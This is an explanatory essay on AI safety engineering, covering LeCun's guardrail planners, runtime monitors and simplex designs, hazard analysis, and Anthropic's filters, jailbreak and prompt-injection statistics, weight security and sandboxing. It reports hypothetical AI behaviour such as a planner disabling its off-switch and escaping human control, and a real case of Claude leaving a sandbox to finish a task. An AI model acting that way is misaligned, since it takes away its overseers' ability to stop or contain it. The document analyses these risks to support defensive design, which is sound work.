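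### A planner with guardrails

LeCun calls his alternative *objective-driven AI*. He set out the architecture in a 2022 paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, and has lectured on it since. *Meta’s Yann LeCun Asks How AIs will Match — and Exceed — Human-level Intelligence* (Currin, 2024) covers a lecture at Columbia University whose title described AI systems that can reason and plan "yet are steerable and safe".

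The central component is a *world model*. It takes the present state of the world and a possible action, and predicts the next state:

*s*ₜ₊₁ = *f*(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ)

Here *s*ₜ is the state at time *t*, *a*ₜ is the action and *f* is the world model. By feeding each prediction back into *f*, the planner can predict the result of a whole sequence of actions *a* before taking any of them. It then gives the predicted states a *task cost* *T*, which is low if they come close to the goal.

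The planner also checks the predicted states against *guardrail objectives*, built-in costs or limits that it must respect while it pursues its task. Let *G*ᵢ be the amount by which a plan breaks guardrail *i*, with zero meaning that it doesn't break it. If the guardrails are hard limits, the planner solves

minimise *T*(*a*) subject to *G*ᵢ(*a*) = 0 for every *i*

and so picks the plan with the lowest task cost among those that break no guardrail. If they are penalties, it solves

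minimise *T*(*a*) + *w*₁*G*₁(*a*) + *w*₂*G*₂(*a*) + …

where each weight *w* sets the price of breaking a guardrail. The 2022 paper is closer to the penalty version, since it adds up the built-in costs with adjustable weights.

Unlike a trained refusal, the guardrails don't depend on how a user phrases the request, because the search applies them to every plan.

### A worked example

Suppose a factory robot has to carry a part to a bench. The straight path takes 20 seconds and passes 0.3 metres from a worker. A path around the shelves takes 60 seconds and stays well away from everyone. The task cost is the time in seconds, and the guardrail requires the robot to stay at least 1 metre from people, so the straight path breaks it by 0.7 metres.

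| Plan | Task cost | Breach | Total if *w* = 50 | Total if *w* = 100 | Under a hard limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight path | 20 | 0.7 m | 55 | 90 | Excluded |
| Around the shelves | 60 | 0 | 60 | 60 | Allowed |

With a weight of 50, the robot takes the straight path and brushes past the worker, because saving 40 seconds outweighs a penalty of 35. The weight has to be above 40 ÷ 0.7, or about 57, to prevent this. A weight of 100 is enough until a pallet blocks the usual detour and the remaining one takes 120 seconds. The robot then takes the straight path again, because its travel time plus penalty comes to 90, compared with 120 for the detour.

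No fixed weight is safe if the task can become important enough. The hard limit rules out the straight path however long the detour becomes. If every path breaks the limit, the robot has to wait, so the designer must make sure that waiting is always possible and safe. It usually is for a robot carrying a part, but a car on a motorway can't safely stop in its lane.

Suppose the worker is standing behind a shelf, and the world model predicts that she will stay there, 2 metres from the path. The predicted breach is zero, so the straight path has a cost of 20 under either version and the robot takes it. She then steps out, and the robot hits her. The hard limit made no difference because it applied to the predicted distance, not the real one.

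A careful designer would make the system reject any plan with more than a 1 in 1,000 chance of a close encounter. But the world model also estimates that chance. If the true chance is 1 in 100 and the model estimates 1 in 2,000, the plan passes. At 200 trips a day, the factory would then average two close encounters a day, while the model predicts one every ten days.

LeCun's argument about refinement works well here. The staff would notice the problem on the first day or so and could correct the model before anyone was badly hurt, provided the robot is slow and light. But they would get no such warning of a harm that happens once in ten years and kills many people.

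### Where the world model is weakest

Searching through many plans makes prediction errors more dangerous, because the search can find a flaw in the world model much as an attacker can find a hole in a sandbox. If a planner considers 1,000 dangerous shortcuts, and its world model has an independent 0.1 per cent chance of missing the danger in each, the chance that at least one looks safe is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. The planner will probably choose that shortcut, since it is quicker than the safe routes. A model that is right about 99.9 per cent of random plans can therefore be wrong much more often about the plans the planner chooses.

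LeCun's preferred type of world model may add a difficulty. A *joint embedding predictive architecture*, or JEPA, learns a simplified description of a scene and makes its predictions within that description, leaving out unpredictable details. This makes sense for video, where predicting every pixel is hopeless. However, a guardrail can only act on what the description keeps. In LeCun and Manyika, LeCun says that animate objects are much harder to predict than inanimate ones, and a safety limit most needs to cover people's sudden movements. Engineers could train the model to keep such details, but they would have to know in advance which ones matter.

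LeCun also wants future systems to estimate how reliable their own predictions are, which would help. When a prediction is uncertain, he advises taking the action, observing the result and correcting the model. He was talking about curiosity in science, and his example was babies throwing toys from a highchair. If an uncertain action might injure someone, the system must not take it, so a planner that is both curious and safe would need to tell the two situations apart before acting.

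A guardrail objective is only partly an engineering control in the sense used for the database permission or the engine casing, because it sits inside the planner and depends on the planner's predictions. By contrast, a bumper that cuts the robot's power on contact works even when the world model is wrong.

### Who writes the costs

In *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2023), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argues that even a perfect world model would not settle what the guardrails should contain. He accepts that the design might lead to controllable and kind AI, but only if someone first works out what to put in the built-in costs.

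LeCun's paper suggests, in words, that an AI's cost might be low when it interacts with people or perceives joy in those nearby, and high when it handles dangerous tools. Byrnes argues that an AI built this way would not care about human welfare and would probably try to escape human control and gain power, using deceit if that helped. He says nobody has yet written down a set of costs that gives strong reason to expect a controllable AI that can still do work as difficult as scientific research.

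To program "joy in nearby humans", engineers would probably train a classifier on faces and voices, and the planner would then search for whatever produces the highest reading. Kindness might do it, but so might a drug or a screen full of smiling faces. The factory robot's guardrail has the same weakness. The designer meant that the robot should not harm or hinder anyone, but the guardrail only requires it to stay 1 metre away from people. A robot that can operate doors could satisfy that rule by locking the worker in a storeroom and taking the straight path.

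LeCun has answered objections of this kind several times, though mostly before Byrnes wrote. In a public exchange in 2019, the computer scientist Stuart Russell argued that a robot sent to fetch coffee would have a reason to stop people switching it off, because it can't fetch coffee when it is off. LeCun replied that competent designers could add new terms to the objective whenever they saw unforeseen bad behaviour, and compared this to how education and laws shape people. In 2023 he wrote on X that a system that optimises its objectives while it runs will satisfy them, and that fitting those objectives to human values is easier than his critics suppose.

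The comparison with law helps up to a point. Legislators do write imperfect rules and amend them when someone finds a loophole. But courts also interpret the rules, and most people roughly understand what a law is for and don't search every possible action for a way round it. Adding terms afterwards is the refinement argument again, and it works only if the designers can still correct the AI when the fault appears.

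LeCun also says that his critics confuse intelligence with a wish to dominate, and points out that the cleverest people are rarely in charge. This is true of people, but Russell's argument doesn't depend on such a wish. For example, the factory robot's planner might minimise a penalty of 1 point for each second a delivery takes and 1,000 points if the robot fails to deliver. If there is a 5 per cent chance that someone switches the robot off on a 20-second trip, the expected penalty is 0.95 × 20 + 0.05 × 1,000 = 69. Spending 10 seconds disabling the switch first reduces the penalty to 30, so the planner will choose to do that unless a guardrail forbids it.

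A designer who thinks of the switch can easily forbid that plan, but thinking of all the other plans to forbid gets harder the more things the AI can do. For a robot that only drives and lifts, LeCun is likely right that a short list of guardrails and some years of correction would be enough. Byrnes's objection is much harder to answer for an AI that can write software and persuade people, which is the kind LeCun ultimately hopes to build.

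### What AMI Labs has built

LeCun left Meta to pursue the idea. His company, AMI Labs, is named after "advanced machine intelligence". Its first funding round was a reported $1 billion (Dina, 2026, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*), and Constantin (2026), in *‘I think he’s completely deluded’*, describes it as a Paris company building world models for industry. According to Nam, it was still developing those JEPA-based models in October 2026.

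The nearest thing to a working version of LeCun's proposal is V-JEPA 2, which he and his colleagues released in 2025 while he was at Meta. It learned from video and could plan the movements of a robot arm that picked up objects and put them down. It chose actions by how close the predicted scene came to a picture of the goal. This demonstrates the world model and the search on a simple task, but the system scored actions only on progress towards the goal and had no guardrail objectives of the kind LeCun proposes.

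AMI Labs has not yet shown a general-purpose planner that stays within its guardrails when a forbidden plan would do the job better. In LeCun and Manyika, LeCun says that advanced machine intelligence is still a scientific question rather than a matter of engineering resources. By his standard, then, the safety of objective-driven AI is at roughly the stage the turbojet had reached in 1930.

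## Putting an unreliable AI component inside a guarded system

LeCun's guardrails sit inside the planner and depend on its predictions. Engineers who certify flight controls and reactor protection systems usually put the limits outside the part they distrust, in a component simple enough to check thoroughly. They assume the distrusted part will eventually fail and design the rest of the system so that such failures do little harm.

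Robin Bloomfield, of City St George's, University of London, and John Rushby, of the American research institute SRI International, want AI developers to work the same way. They have written about critical software for decades and were among the first to propose structured safety cases. In *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (2025), they complain that developers increasingly aim for "safe AI", meaning a model that people can trust by itself, instead of "safe use of AI". They call aligning an opaque model an intractable problem. They think building a safe system around one is also hard, but that engineers know how to start.

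### Why training and prompting are not enough

*Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) describes how engineers come to trust something like an autopilot. The engineers describe its surroundings, decide what it should do, look for hazards and write safety requirements that deal with each one. Then they specify how the autopilot will work and verify that the software meets the specification. This verification depends on knowing how the software works in every circumstance, and nobody knows that about a large language model. Developers therefore have to test the model from outside, using random prompts and red teams, people who try to make it misbehave. Bloomfield and Rushby think such tests give very low confidence.

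A language model produces true and false statements by the same process, so the two engineers call everything it writes a "hallucination". Further training teaches the model to suppress the useless and harmful hallucinations, but the engineers expect it to remain imperfect because it has huge numbers of defects, each of them rare.

Fixing rare defects one by one barely lowers the failure rate when there are many of them. Suppose a model has a million defects, each affecting one request in a billion. Together they spoil one request in a thousand (10⁶ × 10⁻⁹ = 10⁻³). If testers do a lot of work to find and fix a thousand of them, the failure rate falls by only a thousandth. Real defects vary in frequency, and fixing the most common ones first helps much more, but testers may never find the rare ones that remain.

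Like Du and colleagues, Bloomfield and Rushby expect written instructions to fall short. In 2024, the two engineers looked at the safety frameworks of AI companies and governments and found that the proposed remedies were mostly adjustments to the model, which they compared to a fox guarding the henhouse.

The two engineers argue convincingly against relying on training to achieve failure rates as low as a jet engine's. Their argument against alignment research is weaker, because a model that goes wrong once in 10,000 requests leaves far fewer errors for the safeguards to catch than one that goes wrong once in 100. Their reasons don't fully support their advice to stop trying to align models, and they themselves call internal tuning welcome and necessary.

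### A monitor and a simple fallback

In May 2016 a student pilot passed out in an F-16 over Arizona, during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The jet dropped from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Auto GCAS, a system installed on the jets less than two years earlier, detected that the jet was about to hit the ground, rolled the wings level and pulled up. The dive ended less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

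*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes *runtime assurance*, in which a trusted mechanism checks an untrusted controller, such as a person or a neural network, while the system is running. A monitor watches the machine's state and the controller's commands, and a backup controller takes over when the next command would make the machine unsafe.

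The *simplex architecture*, which dates from the 1990s, pairs an untrusted controller with a simpler backup that engineers have already verified. The untrusted controller runs the machine while the machine stays well inside a safe region. Near the edge of that region, a decision module switches control to the backup. Other designs use a filter that changes a dangerous command as little as possible instead of replacing the controller. If a neural network sends a command to accelerate a car hard towards the vehicle in front, the filter might allow gentle acceleration.

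The monitor has to act before the system breaks a safety rule. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and heading toward it at 100 miles an hour. The car has not yet broken a rule against hitting the wall, but no controller can prevent the crash. The safe region therefore contains only states from which the backup can still prevent an accident.

For a car heading for a wall, engineers can calculate the edge of that region. If the car travels at speed *v*, the brakes take a time *t* to respond and then slow the car at a rate *b*, the distance it needs to stop is

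*d* = *vt* + *v*²/(2*b*)

At 20 metres per second, with a delay of half a second and braking at 5 metres per second squared, the stopping distance is 10 + 40 = 50 metres. The neural network may drive until the wall is 50 metres away. Then the backup system applies the brakes, regardless of how the network works or why it was heading for the wall.

But the calculation assumes a dry road. If rain halves the braking to 2.5 metres per second squared, the car needs 90 metres to stop. A monitor that still waits until the car is 50 metres from the wall will let it hit at about 14 metres per second (50 kilometres an hour). Hobbs and colleagues warn that the guarantee no longer holds when the real machine differs too much from its model. LeCun's planner has the same weakness, and its learned world model is much harder to check than a formula for stopping distance.

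Simpler guards don't need a backup controller. An *interlock* blocks an action while some condition holds, such as one that stops an X-ray machine from firing while the room's door is open. A limit on commands, which is simpler still, passes every value inside a fixed range and rejects or reduces the rest.

All these guards are practical for AI because developers replace models often, and engineers don't have to verify the guard again each time. A more complicated model doesn't make the guard harder to verify either. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) similarly describes the simplex design as a way to limit the learned controller's authority without trying to make that controller verifiable. Hobbs and colleagues still want some confidence in the controller. A backup that has to step in every few minutes will eventually face a situation its designers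 didn't account for.

### When the guard needs AI as well

A guard is easiest to trust when it can directly measure what it needs. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) gives the example of a geofence, a boundary that a drone must not cross. A guard can enforce one with a map and the drone's position. A self-driving car's guard is harder to trust because it must locate pedestrians, which usually takes machine learning.

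If the guard uses the same camera and neural network as the driving system, neither will detect a pedestrian whom the network misses. The guard then applies a correct braking formula to a road wrongly classified as empty. A second network with different sensors and training makes this less likely. Bloomfield and Rushby have little doubt that such variety helps, but they say engineers find it very hard to measure how much.

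Language models raise the same problem. Ordinary software can check some of their work, such as whether a proposed timetable puts two trains on one track, but not whether a summary of a legal dispute is fair. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that many checks will themselves need AI, and ask for checkers that are different from the systems they monitor and demonstrably more reliable. Few developers could show today that a checker of open-ended text is more reliable, because they would first need another way to tell good answers from bad.

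### Accidents as missing constraints

Guards also have to enforce the right limits. Certified aircraft software has tended to go wrong because its requirements were flawed. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, no accident of a modern aircraft has come from a failure to verify software against its requirements. Their example of flawed requirements is MCAS, the flight-control software involved in two fatal crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX. A single faulty sensor could make it push the nose down, and nobody had dealt properly with that hazard.

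Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), built a theory of accidents around cases like this. Leveson (2026), in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, writes that most safety tools are 50 to 70 years old and that their assumptions about what causes accidents are no longer complete. Many of the older tools trace an accident to parts that broke. Her model, STAMP, treats safety as a matter of control, in which people and machines must use commands and feedback to keep a process within certain constraints. Thomas (2013), in *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis*, likewise attributes accidents to inadequate control. An accident can happen even when every part works as designed, if no part of the system enforces the constraint that would have prevented it.

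STPA is the hazard analysis that goes with STAMP. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2020) divides it into four steps. The analysts first decide which losses and hazards they care about. They then draw the control structure, showing who or what can command each part. Next, they ask how each command could be unsafe. Finally, they work out how those unsafe commands might come about.

The third step uses a short checklist to identify when a command could be dangerous. The danger can come from giving the command, failing to give it, giving it too early, too late or in the wrong order, or stopping it too soon or continuing it too long. Each danger identified becomes a constraint, such as "the controller shall not provide the command when the door is open". The checklist suits AI components well because using it doesn't require knowing how the controller works inside.

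### The same model in two settings

Jeffrey Snover, a fellow at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, wrote *AI Safety Is a Category Error* after a STAMP workshop at MIT. He compares an AI model to a hard disk. Nobody can judge a disk's safety from its error rate. A hospital is unsafe if the disk holds the only copy of its patient records, but the same disk can be part of a safe system that keeps copies on many disks. Even those copies may not help if they are all in Miami when a hurricane arrives.

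He contrasts his hot dog classifier, which can't hurt anyone, with the same model recommending diagnoses in a rural emergency room, where no doctor checks them and a wrong answer can kill.

The two settings differ in their available fallbacks as well as their stakes. Snover advises engineers to provide a fallback for when the AI goes wrong, such as passing the case to a person. In a city hospital, that person would be a nearby doctor. The rural emergency room has no doctor, so it lacks its best fallback, and the missing doctor is probably also why somebody wanted the AI there.

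Disks come with a specification sheet that gives their expected life and error rates, but Snover acknowledges that AI models have no equivalent. Engineers can often detect that a disk is about to fail, but they have no comparable way of knowing that a model is about to make something up. He calls turning vague worries about AI into measurements the most important unsolved problem in the field. Until someone solves it, his comparison with hard disks describes how he would like to treat AI more than how anyone can treat it now.

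### A dosing assistant, worked through

Suppose the emergency room uses a language model to help with drugs instead of diagnoses. A nurse is on duty and the nearest doctor is an hour away. The assistant reads a patient's notes and sends orders for a strong painkiller to an electronic pump. The hospital's pharmacist allows between 0.05 and 0.1 milligrams per kilogram of body weight, at least four hours apart. (The figures are for illustration only.)

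The analysis starts with losses, which Snover learned in the STAMP workshop to define as anything that would upset a stakeholder. Here the main losses are a patient being harmed by the drug and a patient suffering without it. Applying the STPA checklist to the order "give this dose" produces the following hazards.

| Hazard | Constraint | Guard |
|---|---|---|
| The pump has an order too large for the patient | No more than 0.1 mg per kg | The pump works out the limit from a scale in the bed and rejects larger orders |
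| The patient is allergic to the drug | No drug on the patient's allergy list | The drug cabinet checks the list and stays locked |
| A second dose starts while the first is still acting | Four hours between doses | A clock in the pump blocks the order |
| The pump keeps running after the full dose | Stop at the ordered amount | A separate counter closes the valve |
| A patient in severe pain has no order | A decision within 15 minutes | A timer alerts the nurse, who telephones the doctor |

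For a patient who weighs 60 kilograms, the permitted range is 3 to 6 milligrams. If the assistant misplaces the decimal point and orders 60 milligrams instead of 6, the pump rejects the order and alerts the nurse, whatever caused the mistake.

The pump gets the patient's weight from the bed because an error in the notes could affect both the assistant and the guard. If someone had typed the weight in pounds, the notes would show 132 instead of 60. A pump that used that number would allow 13.2 milligrams, more than twice the safe maximum, and the assistant would probably order too much for the same reason.

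Rejecting an order also has to be safe. A patient can usually wait for a painkiller while the nurse telephones. But suddenly stopping a drip that keeps up a patient's blood pressure may kill the patient, so the fallback might be to continue at the last rate a clinician approved and sound an alarm.

Each guard can fail too, so the analysts have to repeat their analysis with the guards included. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a fire suppression system for an aircraft's electronics, which protects against one hazard but introduces new ones. In the emergency room, a broken bed scale could block every order or raise the limit, so someone has to test it regularly.

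### The errors that get through

Suppose two patients arrive together. One weighs 70 kilograms and has a broken hip. The other weighs 60 kilograms and is struggling to breathe. The assistant mixes up their notes and orders 5 milligrams of the painkiller for the second patient, who is in no pain. Strong painkillers of this kind slow breathing, so this dose could kill the patient.

The assistant based the order on the wrong person's notes, but the order still passes every guard. The dose of 5 milligrams is below the patient's limit of 6, the drug is not on the allergy list, and there was no earlier dose. Checking the patient's wristband doesn't catch the mistake either, because the order carries the right name.

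The hospital could prevent this mistake by limiting what the assistant can read. The nurse would scan the patient's wristband, and the record system would open only that patient's notes. This applies the principle of least privilege, and it would also protect other patients' privacy. But a letter about the first patient could still end up in the second patient's file. To catch that, a guard would have to judge whether the notes made sense together, which would probably require a language model.

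To see how much such errors matter, suppose one order in 100 is dangerously wrong and 70 per cent of those break one of the limits. Even if the guards stop all of these, three dangerous orders in every 1,000 still get through. At 20 orders a day, the emergency room would give a dangerous dose about once every 17 days unless the nurse noticed.

A more reliable pump wouldn't reduce that number, because the pump worked correctly each time. Testing it a million times with excessive orders wouldn't reveal the problem either. The pharmacist could narrow the permitted range, but then the pump would reject more of the correct orders, and a nurse who has to override it several times a night may stop reading the warnings.

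An attacker who hid instructions in a letter could aim for a harmful dose within the range every time, but the dose for this patient could never exceed 6 milligrams.

### What the word "guardrail" hides

AI companies would probably call most of these measures guardrails. In *New white paper* (2024), a news item about a paper on the subject, the University of York suggests that this view of risk control is too simple. Its researchers want to use safety engineering to replace it with more specific and detailed controls, especially for general-purpose AI.

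The guardrail metaphor is misleading because only some of the AI measures called guardrails work like the ones on roads. A guardrail on a mountain road stands at a known bend and stops a car without having to detect that the car is in danger. A hospital that buys a dosing assistant "with guardrails" might be getting a limit in the pump, a second model that reads the orders, or a sentence in the prompt. These rank very differently in the hierarchy of controls.

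York's alternative requires more of people who make such claims. For the dosing assistant, they would have to name the hazard that each control addresses and explain what triggers the control, what it then does and which errors it lets through. The hospital could then see that none of the controls deals with mixed-up notes.

### Learned components in aviation

Auto GCAS guards a human pilot, so its success is only indirect evidence about AI. Aviation is now extending the idea to learned components. *GURU* (2026) describes a design that applies the simplex pattern to a hierarchy of AI agents for engineering and operating mission-critical systems. Learned agents do the demanding work, and a validated tool, such as a physics solver or an algorithm that keeps aircraft apart, is the trusted alternative. A rules engine selects between them.

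The rules for certifying learned components are unfinished. According to *GURU*, guidance from American and European regulators places these components in a development process with independent verification, but the industry is still preparing its joint standard for that process. Jet engine makers, by contrast, already have settled test requirements, such as how fast to fire a bird at a fan.

In an assessment cited by *GURU*, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission expects physics-based models in the roles that matter for safety. Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), a report for Britain's nuclear regulator, recommends considering the whole system before analysing the hazards of the AI component. The report mostly assumes models that stop learning before installation. If a model kept learning, engineers would have to show that every possible change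 in its behaviour was safe, which Adelard considers infeasible in most cases.

A more basic obstacle, also identified by Adelard, is that AI applications generally lack a specification of what they should do, which makes hazard analysis very difficult. A guard needs at least part of such a specification. Someone must be able to define a range of outputs that are safe, or safe enough, in terms the guard can measure.

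Doctors and pharmacists can do this for many drugs because they have long experience of what different doses do, and engineers can do it for a car's stopping distance. Snover's example is harder. "Indigestion" is a good diagnosis for one patient with chest pain and a fatal mistake for another, so no list of permitted diagnoses would protect them both. A guard could require a heart test before the assistant sends anyone with chest pain home, which would probably save lives, but someone would have to think of such a rule for every dangerous confusion. Bloomfield and Rushby doubt that people can easily specify a correct result for an agent that does any work a person can do at a computer, since people often recognize a correct result only when they see it.

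## How Anthropic restricts Claude with filters, permissions and sandboxes

Anthropic, an American company, develops and sells the Claude models. Bloomfield and Rushby doubt that anyone can specify the correct output for this kind of AI. People use Claude to write software, search the web and do office work, often with access to their own files. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse harmful requests, but since 2025 it has also built more and more safeguards around it. Some are filters that keep dangerous knowledge, mainly about biological weapons and hacking, from people who might misuse it. Others limit what Claude can access when it works as an agent.

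### Filters against biological weapons

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with a new set of protections, which it calls AI Safety Level 3. According to *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), these are meant for models that could significantly help people with a basic scientific education to obtain, make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic turned them on because it couldn't rule out that Opus 4 was such a model, and because it wanted to practise running them before it had to.

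Earlier Claude models relied mainly on trained refusal. People get around refusals with *jailbreaks*, prompts that cause a model to act against its training. Anthropic worries most about universal jailbreaks, which extract detailed and accurate answers to most questions in a field. Making a weapon takes many steps, a lot of which tend to fail, so an attacker would need help repeatedly.

Suppose a weapons project needs good answers to 20 questions, and a jailbreak gets each question past the safeguards with a probability of 0.9. The chance of getting all 20 answers is 0.9²⁰, or about 12 per cent. If better safeguards lower the probability for each question to 0.5, the chance of getting all 20 falls to about one in a million. Real attackers can rephrase a question and try again, so their chances are higher than these figures, but each new attempt also gives Anthropic another chance to notice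 them. The filters therefore don't have to hide every fact, and according to Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections*, they do not aim to block single pieces of common information, such as the chemical formula of a nerve agent.

Anthropic calls the filters *Constitutional Classifiers*. They are separate language models that read the user's messages and Claude's answers in real time and block a narrow range of harmful content. The developers first wrote a "constitution" that sorts uses into prohibited, clearly permitted and borderline. They then generated artificial conversations of each kind and trained the classifiers on them.

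A classifier works even when Claude fails to refuse, as an engineering control should. But the classifier is also a language model, so the same phrasing may cause both to fail. Anthropic expects some jailbreaks to succeed and has added slower, more accurate monitors that search past conversations for them. It also pays outsiders who report new ones. When Anthropic learns of a jailbreak, it generates many variations and retrains a classifier on them. It expects this to take days to weeks. Retrofitting aircraft takes much longer, but a jailbreak can also spread much faster than a crack grows in a fan blade.

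### How much the filters catch, and what they block by mistake

In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Sharma and colleagues tested the first version on 10,000 artificially generated jailbreak prompts. The classifiers cut the share of prompts that succeeded against the Claude model of the time from 86 per cent to 4.4 per cent. They also raised the refusal rate for ordinary users' requests by 0.38 percentage points and the computation needed to run the model by 23.7 per cent.

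A later version has improved on those figures. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that judges each answer together with the conversation before it. A first check, which needs little computing power, screens every exchange and passes only suspicious ones to a second check that needs more. This cut the computing power required to one-fortieth of what their simplest classifier of that kind used, and the system refused only 0.05 per cent of real traffic. On a million harmless requests, the first version would have added about 3,800 refusals and the later one about 500.

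Those figures come from a filter that covers a narrow subject. In June 2026 Anthropic extended its strictest filtering to hacking, where harmful and legitimate requests are harder to tell apart because anyone repairing a security flaw first has to find it. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explains that when a user asks Fable 5 about certain topics, a weaker model, Opus 4.8, answers instead. This happened in less than 5 per cent of sessions. Anthropic admits that the filters sometimes caught harmless requests, because it had set them conservatively to release the model sooner.

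In the next version, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different filters, so any difference in their scores comes from the filters. The developer who blogs as paddo pointed out in *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (2026) that Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points lower than Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench, a test of work at a computer's command line, although the tasks had nothing to do with hacking. He also noticed that in Anthropic's own attack tests, every successful attack ran on the weaker fallback model.

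Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two 5.1 models describes the extra blocking as a safety margin that the company will keep wide while it improves the classifiers. A filter's false alarms mostly affect people with legitimate work in biology or security, who are also best placed to build defences. A heavier engine casing has drawbacks too, but it does not make the engine useless to some passengers.

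Anthropic can't avoid this trade-off by returning to trained refusal. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports tests of the model as an agent without the additional safeguards used in production. Of the models tested, Opus 5.5 helped most often with legitimate and borderline security tasks, but it also refused malicious requests least often.

### Exceptions for vetted users

Some people need the answers that the filters block. From the start, Anthropic has exempted organisations from particular filters after checking that they are legitimate, have basic security and have followed its rules. It still monitors them and can turn the filters back on.

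Anthropic now uses this arrangement to sell the model in two versions. According to its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), anyone can use Fable 5.2, while organisations in biomedical research and cybersecurity can apply for access to Mythos 5.2, the same model with looser filters. These exemptions let Anthropic keep the filters strict for everyone else, but the dangerous capability is still in the model, and safety depends on the company giving each user the right version.

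Anthropic itself can also fail to apply its filters. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a lapse that better classifiers would not have prevented, because the classifiers weren't running.

Anthropic also decides for itself when a model needs stronger protections. The Next Web reports that Anthropic rewrote its threshold for novel weapons, which had covered AI that could "significantly help" people trying to make them and now covers AI that could "functionally substitute" for scarce human experts. Anthropic acknowledges that its models may give significant help, but judges that they fall short of the new threshold. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agrees with that judgement for Mythos 5.2, but in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) he asks what test result would have led to the opposite conclusion. An engine maker knows before a test which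 results would fail, because the regulator has published the limit.

### Protecting the weights

Anyone who stole Claude's *weights*, the numbers that training produces, could run it on other computers without the classifiers, monitoring or vetting. Anthropic therefore introduced more than 100 security controls along with the filters. For example, an employee who needs access to the weights must give a reason, use a physical security key and get a second person's approval, and the permission is temporary.

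Anthropic also uses a more unusual control that relies on the weights' large size: it limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold them. If the weights fill two terabytes, a thief could copy them in under six hours at 100 megabytes a second. At 1 megabyte a second, the copy would take 23 days, giving the security team time to notice. The limit works even if the thief has already broken into the network, provided that it covers every route out. In 2025 Anthropic called its version preliminary and said that it might eventually have to keep the weights behind an air gap.

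The company designed these measures against criminals, terrorists, corporate spies and ordinary dishonest employees. It did not claim they would stop a government that specifically targeted Anthropic, or an insider with high-level access. It has since tightened them. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a campaign that began in April 2026, when the company moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. Its computing clusters now block all outbound traffic by default, and fewer people and programs have permanent access to the systems that hold the weights.

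### The limit set by open weights

None of these layers restricts people who can download the weights of a comparably capable model. They can run it on their own computers without the classifiers, and can probably remove its refusals with a little further training. Anthropic concedes that if it released its weights, it might be difficult or impossible for its safeguards to pass the required tests.

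Improving Claude's filters further also won't stop a person who wants help with a weapon if another developer publishes the weights of a model with as much knowledge of biology as Claude, because that person can use the other model. Leaving dangerous material out of the training data would still help, but only if the developer who publishes the weights has done it.

So the filters mainly delay public access to dangerous skills. If Claude is a year ahead of the best downloadable model in one of these skills, strict filters and good security delay access by about a year. Laboratories and governments could use that year to prepare, for instance by screening orders for synthetic DNA. This benefit is real but much more temporary than the protection from an engine casing, which doesn't depend on what other manufacturers sell.

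### Why better agents can carry more risk

For agents, the main concern is what Claude can do with its tools. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, an engineering article from May 2026, divides the risk into the likelihood of a failure and the blast radius:

risk = likelihood × blast radius

Training makes Claude less likely to do harm, but wider access increases the damage it could do. A year before the article, Anthropic would have refused to give Claude enough access to take down one of the company's internal services. By May 2026, that level of access was routine.

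Suppose a coding agent makes a destructive mistake once in 1,000 tasks and can reach only a test folder that would cost $1,000 to replace. The expected loss is $1 per task. Its successor makes such a mistake once in 10,000 tasks, so the company gives it access to a live service, where a mistake could cost $1 million. The expected loss is now $100 per task, a hundred times higher, even though the new agent is ten times more reliable.

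Containment limits the second factor. If the company gave the new agent only the test folder, the expected loss would fall to 10 cents, but the agent couldn't repair the live service. Anthropic made a similar choice in April 2026, when it judged the blast radius of its Claude Mythos Preview model too large for a general release.

The likelihood may not keep falling either. Anthropic's engineers observe that more capable models make fewer mistakes but are also better at finding ways to reach a goal that nobody thought to block. They have seen Claude leave a sandbox to finish a task, with no attacker involved.

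Attackers can make misbehaviour more likely by hiding instructions in material that the agent reads. On a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan, such attacks succeeded against Claude Opus 4.7 about 0.1 per cent of the time on a single attempt. When the attacker could adapt and try 100 times, the rate rose to between 5 and 6 per cent. It would have reached about 10 per cent (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰) if the attempts had been independent, so in some situations every attempt seems to fail. Either rate matters for an agent that reads thousands of messages and web pages. Anthropic later reported that Mythos 5 had achieved the best result yet on a Gray Swan benchmark of this kind, but the company doesn't expect training alone ever to stop every attack.

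### Approvals that people stop reading

Claude Code is a programming agent that runs on the user's computer. At first, it could read files freely but needed the user's permission to change a file, run a command or use the network. Users approved about 93 per cent of its requests.

That figure alone doesn't prove that people were careless, since most of the requests were probably harmless. But Anthropic also found that people pay less attention to each request as the number grows. Someone who has approved 50 harmless commands may approve a harmful one without reading it. In the CDC's terms, this approval step is only an administrative control.

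Anthropic then added a sandbox that lets Claude change files inside the project folder and blocks network access unless the user allows it. Claude no longer had to ask permission for actions that the sandbox made safe, so the number of permission requests fell by 84 per cent. Unusually for a restriction, the sandbox made the product more convenient, because users had fewer requests to answer.

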